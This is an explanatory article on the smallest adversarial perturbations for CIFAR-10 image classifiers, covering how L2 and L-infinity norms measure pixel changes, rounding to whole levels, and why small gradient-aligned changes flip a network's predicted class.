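# The smallest adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10: L2 and L-infinity size, visibility and misclassification

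## CIFAR-10, image classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. In an image, the perturbation changes pixel values, often so slightly that most people see no difference. Researchers usually report its size as either the L2 norm, which measures all the changes together, or the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs on which experiments run quickly.

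### The dataset

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has the other 10,000, 1,000 from each class.

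Each image is stored as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Researchers generally divide these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one step on the original scale (one level) equals 1/255, or about 0.004. If x is the list of rescaled values, a perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the perturbed image is x + δ. Each entry of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid.

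### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes those 3,072 numbers and returns one of the ten class names. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a small one whose layers are easy to follow.

Its first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a 3-by-3 patch with separate weights for red, green and blue, making 27 weights in all. The patch slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies the 27 pixel values under the patch by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The output is 64 grids of numbers, each showing where some local pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Another layer of 64 filters does the same to these grids, and a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which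 halves the height and width. Two layers of 128 filters and a second pooling step follow. The remaining numbers go through two layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. The last layer produces ten numbers, one per class.

These ten numbers are the scores, or logits. A final function, softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner's network labelled 80% of the test images correctly. The best networks of the time reached 95%, and by 2021 the best accuracy had risen to about 99.5%.

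How close is a correct label to flipping? The margin measures this in units of score. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = z_correct(x) − max z_other(x)

Suppose a picture of a horse gets a score of 6.1 for "horse", 4.0 for "deer" and less for everything else. The margin is then 2.1. A perturbation that brings the margin below zero makes the classifier's label wrong. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe an attacker as trying to maximise the same quantity with its sign reversed.

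The gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope gives the change in the margin per unit of change in that value while the rest stay put. If the slope for one red value is 0.5, then raising that value by one level lifts the margin by about 0.5 × 1/255, or 0.002. For small perturbations these effects approximately add up:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

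where g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes. The approximation gets worse as δ grows, and the slopes jump wherever a different class becomes the runner-up.

The gradient takes little computation because back-propagation finds all 3,072 slopes in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the scores to the input. Training uses the same procedure to compute slopes for the weights and adjust them, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

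### What counts as an adversarial example

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the definition as three conditions. Take a classifier F, an original image x whose correct class is c, and an altered image x′. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

- F(x) = c, so the classifier labels the original correctly;
- F(x′) ≠ c, so it labels the altered image wrongly;
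- D(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the distance between the two images, by some measure D, is within a limit ε.

Requiring that the original image be classified correctly affects the statistics. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change to the other 20% of images. Counting those images as zeros in an average understates the size of the perturbations.

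The distance condition is a substitute for what people care about, which is whether the two images look the same. Informal definitions refer to appearance directly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the striking cases as those in which the two images appear identical to the human eye, and Sharif and colleagues argue that earlier work also implicitly meant visual similarity. But a search algorithm may try thousands of candidate images, and it is impractical to show each one to a person, whereas a distance can be computed immediately. The formula therefore uses distance and includes no human judgement. Carlini and Wagner, who use such distances throughout, concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity".

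Treating F(x′) ≠ c as a mistake also assumes that c is still the correct label for the altered image, which the distance limit is supposed to guarantee.

Some definitions are narrower. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) require the perturbation to be the smallest that changes the label, though they add that this does not always hold in practice. Under the three-condition definition, a perturbation ten times larger than necessary still qualifies if it stays within ε.

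### Two discoveries in 2013

Biggio and Roli trace the study of deliberate attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2013, two groups developed gradient-based attacks on more complex models from quite different starting points.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, the computer security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a classifier's output downhill while staying within a maximum distance of the starting point. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords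 to a PDF but can hardly remove them without breaking the file, so they allowed only additions, and 5 to 10 were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The distance limit represented the attacker's effort, not the visibility of the changes.

The other group wanted to understand what neural networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. Biggio and Roli report that the group expected visible changes to the background or the object itself. The changes were almost imperceptible. The group used them to make AlexNet, a well-known network for large photographs, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", and called such images "adversarial examples".

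A perturbation's effect on a classifier depends greatly on its direction as well as its size, as a comparison with random noise on handwritten digits shows. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

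Neither group used CIFAR-10. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported an early result on that dataset in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They perturbed each test image with a single gradient step, and a convolutional network mislabeled 87% of the perturbed images.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, such as "ship" for an image of a horse, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. On CIFAR-10 each image has nine possible targets, and the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the nine targeted ones. Perturbation sizes reported for targeted attacks depend on how the experimenter picks the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target for each image, a random one, and the hardest. Only the easiest-target figure is comparable with an untargeted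 result.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the predicted labels or confidences (query access). Gray-box attacks fall in between. Attacks can succeed even with limited knowledge. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute PDF detector on only 100 samples, attacked the substitute, and found that the resulting files got past the real detector nearly as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

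White-box access is the natural choice for measuring how small a perturbation can be. The smallest change that flips the label depends on the model and the image, not on the attacker, and an attacker who can compute exact gradients has the best chance of getting close to it.

### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families. A minimal-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier mislabel an image, and its result for each image is the size of δ. A fixed-budget attack tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible while keeping the norm of δ within a budget ε, and its result for each image is whether the classifier mislabeled it.

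Researchers usually summarize minimal-norm results by the median or mean size over many images. They summarize fixed-budget results by the attack success rate or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when each is attacked within the budget. The individual sizes carry more information, because they give the success rate at any budget and cannot be recovered from the success rate at one budget. For example, if five images have minimal sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.3 and the success rate at a budget of 0.25 is two out of five.

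An attack can show that a perturbation of a certain size works, but not that every smaller one would fail. When an attack fails, its search method may be the reason. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues' neural-network detectors seemed much harder to evade than their other detectors, but only because the gradient was close to zero over wide regions, which stalled the search. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and took the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. This is still an upper bound on the true minimum, but a much tighter one than a single attack provides.

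Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker with some freedom to alter the input would use all of it and aim for a confident error, because a slight shift of the decision threshold easily defeats an image that only just crosses the decision boundary. This seems right for security. They accept, however, that minimal perturbations are suited to analysing a model's sensitivity, which is what matters when asking how little an image has to change and whether anyone could see the change.

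### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed images with their original, correct labels, so that it learns to resist the perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with a fast one-step attack, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that later work adopted, as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that increases the model's error most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the error on those perturbed images, and training repeats both steps. Their CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 46% under a strong white-box attack. They chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture visual similarity, so the training relies on the same stand-in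 for similarity as the definition. If the budget admits images that people would label differently, the procedure trains the model to give them the original label anyway, a risk that Sharif and colleagues raise. This does happen on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates, from a small study with people, that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images.

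## How L2 and L-infinity measure the size of a change

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 changes. A norm condenses that list into one number, which is zero only if nothing changes. The distance between two images is the norm of their difference. The formulas for L2 and L-infinity are:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ₃₀₇₂|

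The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, with 3,072 coordinates instead of two or three. The vertical bars in the L-infinity formula drop the sign, so a change of −4 counts as 4.

If the four values of a toy image change by +3, −4, 0 and +12 levels, the squares of the changes are 9, 16, 0 and 144. These add up to 169, so the L2 norm is 13 levels. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 12 levels. On the 0-to-1 scale, the two norms are 13/255 = 0.051 and 12/255 = 0.047. If the values change by +6, −6, +6 and −6 instead, the L2 norm falls only slightly, to 12 levels, but the L-infinity norm halves to 6.

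Both norms belong to a family, the Lp norms, in which the number p sets how heavily large changes count:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ₃₀₇₂|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For the changes +3, −4, 0 and +12, the Lp norm is 19 at p = 1, 13 at p = 2 and 12.05 at p = 4. As p grows, the norm approaches 12, the size of the largest change, hence the name "L-infinity". Some experiments also use "L0", the number of values or pixels that change.

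Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels, regardless of how much the others change. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the rest.

### How far apart the two norms can be

Two inequalities link the norms. Write M for the L-infinity norm of δ. One of the squares in the L2 formula is M², and none of the others is negative, so the sum is at least M². No square is larger than M², and there are 3,072 of them, so the sum is at most 3,072 × M². Taking square roots gives

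‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √3072 × ‖δ‖∞ ≈ 55.4 × ‖δ‖∞

The L2 norm equals the L-infinity norm when only one value changes, and reaches 55.4 times the L-infinity norm when every value changes by the same amount. Turning an all-black image all white produces an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 55.43, which Sharif and colleagues give as the maximum for images of this size.

A change of 8/255 in every value has an L2 norm of 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74. The same change in a single value has an L2 norm of 0.03.

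Real perturbations fall between the extremes. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports both norms for an attack that minimises L2 on a CIFAR-10 network. The average L2 norm was 0.42 and the average L-infinity norm was 0.04, a ratio of about 10. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.42 would change each value by only 1.9 levels if it were spread evenly, but the largest change was typically about 10 levels, so the attack evidently changed some values much more than others.

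This is why the upper bound tends to give a generous budget when converting from one norm to the other. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) compared their attack, which had an L-infinity limit of 10 levels, with two attacks that only accept an L2 limit. For their images of 299 × 299 pixels, the bound gives an L2 limit of about 20, but their own attack's perturbations had an average L2 size of only 8.33. They acknowledge that the conversion is not rigorous and makes the task easier for the L2 attacks. Lowering the limit from 20 to 12 raised one L2 attack's average number of queries to the classifier from 2,224 to 4,971.

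Which of two changes is larger can also depend on the norm. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows this with MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Excluding 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest two images of different digits in L2 are a 4 and a 9. Their difference has an L2 norm of 2.83 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel, added to a 4, has an L2 norm of 4.8 and an L-infinity norm of at most 0.3. Replacing the digit is therefore a smaller change than adding noise in L2, but a larger one in L-infinity. Goodfellow prefers to limit L-infinity for such images because this stops an attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke.

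### One L2 length, spread four ways

If an attacker spreads an L2 length r evenly over k values, each value changes by r/√k. Here is what that means for r = 0.5, a common L2 budget on CIFAR-10:

| Where the change goes | Values changed | Change to each, in levels | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value in the image | 3,072 | 2.3 | 0.009 |
| A 4-by-4 grey patch | 48 | 18.4 | 0.072 |
| All three channels of one pixel | 3 | 73.6 | 0.289 |
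| One channel of one pixel | 1 | 127.5 | 0.5 |

"Grey" means red, green and blue change by the same amount, so the patch becomes lighter or darker without a colour cast. In the last row, one channel changes by half its full range.

All four perturbations have exactly the same L2 norm, although they look quite different to a person. Their L-infinity norms differ by a factor of up to 55, but the L-infinity norm is the same whether one value changes by 8 levels or all 3,072 do. Neither norm depends on the position or sign of the changes. Scattering the 48 changes in the patch over the whole image, and making half of them positive and half negative, would leave both norms the same.

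### Root-mean-square change and PSNR

Some papers report the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 norm divided by √3072. This is how much each value would change if all 3072 changed by the same amount. An L2 norm of 0.5 gives an RMS change of 0.009, or 2.3 levels, as in the first row of the table. The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMS change.

Engineers who compare image compression methods often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which puts the RMS change on a logarithmic scale. For a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, it is

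PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / RMS) ≈ 34.9 − 20 × log₁₀(‖δ‖₂) decibels

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the L2 norm adds about 6 decibels. An L2 norm of 0.5 corresponds to 40.9 decibels, and a change of 8/255 in every value corresponds to 30.1.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, mention the use of PSNR in compression as a reason to accept L2 as an imperfect measure of similarity. But PSNR is not an independent check on L2, because for images of a fixed size it depends only on the L2 norm. All four perturbations in the table therefore have the same PSNR, 40.9 decibels.

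### Why published numbers are often not comparable

The simplest mistake when reading these sizes is to assume the wrong pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner state that they measure on the 0-to-1 scale, so switching a grey-scale pixel from fully on to fully off counts as 1, not 255. Other papers measure in levels from 0 to 255, sometimes without saying so. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) sets the step size of an iterative attack to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, rounded down. This gives ten steps if ε is 8 but none if ε is 8/255, so ε has to be in levels.

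The largest possible values can help identify the scale of a reported change. On the 0-to-1 scale, no L-infinity norm or RMS change can exceed 1, and no L2 norm on CIFAR-10 can exceed 55.43. Goodfellow's lecture reproduces a table of attacks with RMS changes of about 17, which must therefore be in levels on the 0-to-255 scale. On a CIFAR-10 image, an RMS change of 17 levels corresponds to an L2 norm of 3.7 on the 0-to-1 scale.

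Preprocessing causes a similar problem. Many classifiers shift and rescale pixel values before the first layer, and Bu and colleagues found no standard way of doing it. Among the classifiers they list for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, one divides each value by 255 and subtracts 0.5. Another doubles the divided value and subtracts 1, and others only subtract a mean from the original value. The subtracted constant cancels in the difference between two images, but the scaling changes the size of that difference. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale has a norm of 0.5, 1 or 127.5, respectively, after these three kinds of preprocessing.

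*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes another variant, which normalises each colour channel by its own mean and standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, dividing by it makes every change four times larger. An experimenter who mistakenly applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values then allows only 2 levels of change in the actual image, and the model appears more robust than it is. If the three channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts the L2 norm back, so the experimenter has to undo the normalisation before computing the norm.

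Papers also use "L2" for different quantities, which can cause confusion. Many attacks minimise the squared norm because its gradient is simpler, and a squared norm of 0.25 is easy to misread as a norm of 0.25 when the norm is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as the "root-mean-square" (RMS) distance, although their formula contains no mean. On CIFAR-10, the L2 norm is about 55 times the RMS distance. Averaging over 1,024 pixels instead of 3,072 values multiplies the RMS by √3, or about 1.7. Bu and colleagues report their attack on large images both as an average L2 norm of 8.33 and as an average MSE of 0.00026. The two figures are consistent (8.33² divided by 268,203 values is 0.00026), but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think they described entirely different perturbations.

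Image size affects the L2 norm even when everyone uses the same formula. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. A change of 8/255 in every value then has an L2 norm of 12.2, seven times the CIFAR-10 figure. Enlarging a perturbed CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a 7-by-7 block has the same effect. Every change occurs 49 times, so the L2 norm grows by √49 = 7, while the L-infinity norm, the RMS change and the PSNR stay the same.

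Carlini and Wagner warn that their results for different models are not directly comparable, as their L2 figures illustrate. Their attack needed an average L2 norm of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target class. An untargeted attack needed 0.32 on ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The ImageNet perturbation is nearly twice as large in L2, but its RMS change is 0.16 levels, compared with 0.78 on CIFAR-10.

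### Rounding to whole levels

An RMS change of 0.78 levels raises a practical problem because PNG, JPEG and BMP, the image formats most common in machine learning, store pixel values as whole numbers (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *DMS*). A few formats, such as OpenEXR, allow fractions. A neural network accepts any number as input, so most attacks search over fractional values, and anyone saving the result in a whole-number format has to round it.

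The original pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding removes a change of less than half a level and turns a change between 0.5 and 1.5 levels into 1. For example, changes of +0.4, −0.4, +0.7 and −1.2 levels become 0, 0, +1 and −1. The L2 norm falls only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.41 levels, but rounding alters the pattern that changed the label. Because a minimal perturbation only just pushes the margin below zero, a slightly different pattern can leave it above zero, and the classifier then gives the correct label again.

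Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, worked out what rounding does to the L2 norm on average. If the changes are large compared with one level, the rounding error of each value is spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, and its mean square is 1/12 of a squared level. For a perturbation of L2 norm ρ in an image of n values, with Δ = 1/255 as the size of one level, the expected squared norm after rounding is

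ρ² + nΔ²/12

On CIFAR-10 the second term is 0.0039. Rounding therefore increases an L2 norm of 0.5 to about 0.504, a negligible change, and a norm of 0.17 to about 0.18. The formula fails for very small changes, where rounding removes more than it adds. Rounding erases an evenly spread perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.109, because every value changes by less than half a level.

Rounding to whole levels can change an attack's results more than it changes the norm of a given perturbation. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks with and without rounding on a CIFAR-10 network that was 92.7% accurate. A 100-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 97% of images without rounding and 87% with it. The average L2 norm was 0.38 both times, but that average covers only the successes. Without rounding, Zhang and colleagues' own attack found smaller perturbations than the attack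 of Rony and colleagues, with average norms of 0.18 and 0.20. With rounding, it found larger ones, with averages of 0.30 and 0.21. By the formula, random rounding would raise 0.18 only to 0.19, so most of the increase to 0.30 presumably occurs because the search has to find larger perturbations that still work in whole levels.

Rounding weakens attacks more on larger images, because the same L2 norm is spread over many more values. Bu and colleagues tested 20 published attack and verification tools and found that rounding reduced the success rate of 14. On ImageNet, rounding cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool, another attack designed to find small perturbations, from 100% to 23%. These figures come from the tools' default settings, which differ in other ways too, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

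Rounding does little harm to a perturbation that is large or already consists of whole levels. Carlini and Wagner point out that rounding rarely matters for the one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. Bu and colleagues removed a tiny rounding loss from the same type of attack by replacing a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 levels, with 76/255. Budgets such as 8/255 are convenient because a change of exactly 8 levels needs no rounding.

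To find minimal perturbations, Carlini and Wagner first solve the problem with fractional values and round each one to the nearest level. If rounding spoils the attack, they repair it with a greedy search over images with whole-number values, which changes one value at a time and takes the most useful change at each step without planning ahead. Suppose that rounding leaves the margin at +0.01, and that changing a well-chosen value by one level lowers it by about 0.002. Six such changes would make the label wrong again. They would add very little to the norm, because an L2 norm of 0.17 already corresponds to about 1,880 values that each change by one level.

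Carlini and Wagner report that this greedy search never failed for any of their attacks. Bu and colleagues found that an untargeted version of the attack on MNIST succeeded on 88% of images after plain rounding and on 100% with the greedy search. The search takes extra computation because it uses the network's gradients repeatedly.

Other repairs choose the direction of rounding more carefully. Zhu and colleagues use the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional value up or down. Bonnet and colleagues weigh the effect of each choice on the classifier against how easily a statistical detector could flag it. An attack can also round during the search, so that later steps can compensate for the errors. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got an average L2 norm of 1.43 when their attack rounded only at the end, 0.32 when it rounded after every step, and 0.28 when it also adjusted the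 length of each step to allow for rounding.

Bonnet and colleagues call the usual definition of a minimal perturbation incorrect because it permits images that no ordinary file can store. That seems too strong for studies of how sensitive a network is, where fractional inputs are legitimate. The objection is fair when the question is whether a person can see the change, since the images people look at normally come from whole-number pixel values. In that case, the norm should be measured after rounding, on an image that the classifier still gets wrong.

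## Why a very small change can flip the predicted class

A decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin between their scores is zero. The minimal-norm perturbation is the shortest step that takes an image just across the nearest boundary. If the margin is linear near the image, simple formulas give the length of that step and show how thousands of tiny changes add up to a wrong label.

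### The distance to a flat boundary

When the margin is linear, it changes by exactly the sum of the slopes (g₁, g₂ and so on) times the pixel changes. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most s. Lowering a value with a positive slope by s, or raising one with a negative slope by s, reduces the margin by s times the size of the slope. The attacker can do this to every value at once, for a total reduction of s × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁. The margin reaches zero when s‖g‖₁ = m(x), so

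smallest L-infinity norm = m(x) / ‖g‖₁

The optimal perturbation changes every value by this full amount, against the sign of its slope, even where the slope is tiny.

Under an L2 limit, it pays to change the values with steep slopes more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of L2 length r can reduce the margin by at most r‖g‖₂, and only one that points exactly opposite to the gradient achieves this. Therefore

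smallest L2 norm = m(x) / ‖g‖₂

and the optimal perturbation is δ = −m(x) g / ‖g‖₂², which changes each value in proportion to its slope.

L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The size of the smallest perturbation in an Lp norm is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

Suppose the margin is 5 and all 3,072 slopes have size 0.5. Then ‖g‖₂ is 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7 and ‖g‖₁ is 0.5 × 3,072 = 1,536. The smallest L2 norm is 5/27.7 = 0.18, and the smallest L-infinity norm is 5/1,536 = 0.0033, or 0.83 levels. The change to each value lowers the margin by only 0.0016. The same perturbation is the smallest in both norms because all the slopes are the same size.

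Real slopes vary. If 768 of them instead have size 1 and the other 2,304 have size 1/3, the L1 norm is still 1,536, so the best L-infinity perturbation still changes every value by 0.83 levels. But the L2 norm of the gradient rises to 32, and the smallest L2 perturbation shrinks to 0.156, changing the steep values by 1.25 levels and the others by 0.42. After rounding to whole levels, the L-infinity perturbation changes every value by one level, which lowers the margin by 6.0 and still flips the label. The rounded L2 perturbation changes only the steep values, by one level each, which lowers the margin by only 3.0 and leaves the label correct.

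With ten classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of the other nine, and the nearest may not be the one with the runner-up. If "deer" trails "horse" by 2.1 and the gradient of that gap has an L2 norm of 10, the boundary is 0.21 away. If "dog" trails by 3.0 but the gradient of its gap has a norm of 20, its boundary is only 0.15 away. The attack *DeepFool* (2015) divides the gap by the gradient norm for every other class, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats the calculation because real boundaries are not flat.

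### How well the formula fits real networks

The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the sign pattern that is optimal for L-infinity. It adds ε × sign(gradient of the loss) to the image, where ε is the budget and the loss is the error that training minimises. It needs one backward pass and always uses the whole budget, so it does not look for the smallest perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it caused an 87% error rate with a budget of 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The images had been preprocessed so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget does not translate directly into pixel levels. That one straight step caused so many errors suggests that the slopes at the original image are a reasonable guide to what happens further away.

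The formula can still be wrong in either direction, because the slopes change along the way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) turns it into a guarantee by replacing the gradient at the image with the steepest gradient nearby. If the margin is 5 and the gradient's L2 norm never exceeds 50 within a distance of 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 5/50 = 0.1 can flip the label. The guarantee also holds for networks whose slopes change abruptly, such as those whose units replace negative sums with zero. The steepest gradient is hard to find, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

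Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested the linear explanation on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of the same design using several gradient-reducing methods, each at many strengths, and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 levels. The share of images whose predicted label changed depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, whichever method was used. This held even though the attack took many steps and could have exploited curvature.

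### Random noise of the same length

The signs of a random perturbation are unrelated to the signs of the slopes, so most of its effects cancel. A random perturbation of L2 length r typically changes the margin by r‖g‖₂/√3072, which is 55 times less than the best perturbation of that length. In the example with equal slopes, random noise of length 0.18 typically moves the margin up or down by 0.09, so a fall of 5 would be 55 standard deviations from the mean.

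Random noise must be √3072 ≈ 55 times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation for its typical effect on the margin to equal the margin itself. Its L2 norm is then 10, or about 46 levels per color value, which is visible as heavy grain. Even at that length, only about one random perturbation in six flips the label of a linear two-class model, because half raise the margin and about a third lower it too little.

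*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared the two kinds of noise for simple classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the square-root rule to curved boundaries. Their proof requires the boundaries to be very flat. For a single random direction and images of CIFAR-10's size, the radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. They could not measure curvature directly, so they looked at two-dimensional slices, where the boundaries appeared nearly straight except where three classes met.

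They also studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker can combine m randomly chosen directions freely but cannot use any others. The smallest perturbation should then be √(3072/m) times the unrestricted minimum. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the measured sizes were 1% above this prediction when m was a quarter of the 3072 dimensions and 10% above it when m was a hundredth. An attacker limited to about 31 random directions therefore needs a perturbation only about 11 times the unrestricted minimum.

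The same cancellation makes training on random noise a poor substitute for adversarial training. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of +ε or −ε in every pixel. The fast gradient sign method still made it mislabel 86% of images, compared with 89% for an ordinary network and 18% for an adversarially trained one.

### Networks that are nearly linear

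Small perturbations can change the predicted class because gradients are large relative to margins. For a linear classifier with a margin of 5 to keep its prediction under every change of up to 8 levels, its average slope would have to be at most 0.05, a tenth of the slope in the example. Researchers disagree about why ordinary training does not produce slopes this small.

Goodfellow and colleagues think networks are vulnerable to small changes because they are nearly linear. Designers choose components that behave linearly because they are easier to train, and in a linear model many small effects add up. If n weights have an average size of w, changing every input by ε can shift the output by εwn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. If this explanation is right, even the simplest linear models should be vulnerable. A linear classifier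 that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25.

The explanation assumes that the weights w do not shrink as the number of input values n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that they do, because the standard way of setting a network's starting weights makes their typical size proportional to 1/√n. The total effect then grows with √n instead of n. They proved this for a wide class of untrained networks and checked it on trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, copying each pixel into a block. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grew with √n, as predicted, and accuracy on clean images did not change. Strong enough adversarial training removed the growth, so larger images do not necessarily lead to steeper gradients.

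Linearity also does not explain some of the evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples exploit places where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. Near-linearity explains why a gradient step is such an effective attack. But a linear function can have gentle slopes, so near-linearity alone does not explain why training produces steep slopes in directions that people ignore.

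### Boundaries in many dimensions

Other explanations are geometric. For many simple shapes in thousands of dimensions, any surface that cuts the shape into sizeable parts passes close to most of its volume. If images were distributed this way, every decision boundary would pass close to most of them, and no classifier could be both accurate and robust.

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) gives formulas for a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Two classes of points scatter around two centres with random noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a linear classifier draws its boundary halfway between the centres. If each centre is 3σ from the boundary, the classifier gets about 0.1% of points wrong. In 3,072 dimensions, each point's noise has a length of about 55σ. A perturbation a tenth as long, 5.5σ,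 puts over 99% of points on the wrong side if it moves each point straight towards the boundary.

That perturbation also removes nearly all of the real difference between the classes, since a shift of 6σ would turn one class exactly into the other. Shi and Ding argue that such a change should not count as adversarial. When they put a separate limit on movement along the line between the class centres, robust linear classifiers become possible at about the same class separation that accurate ones need.

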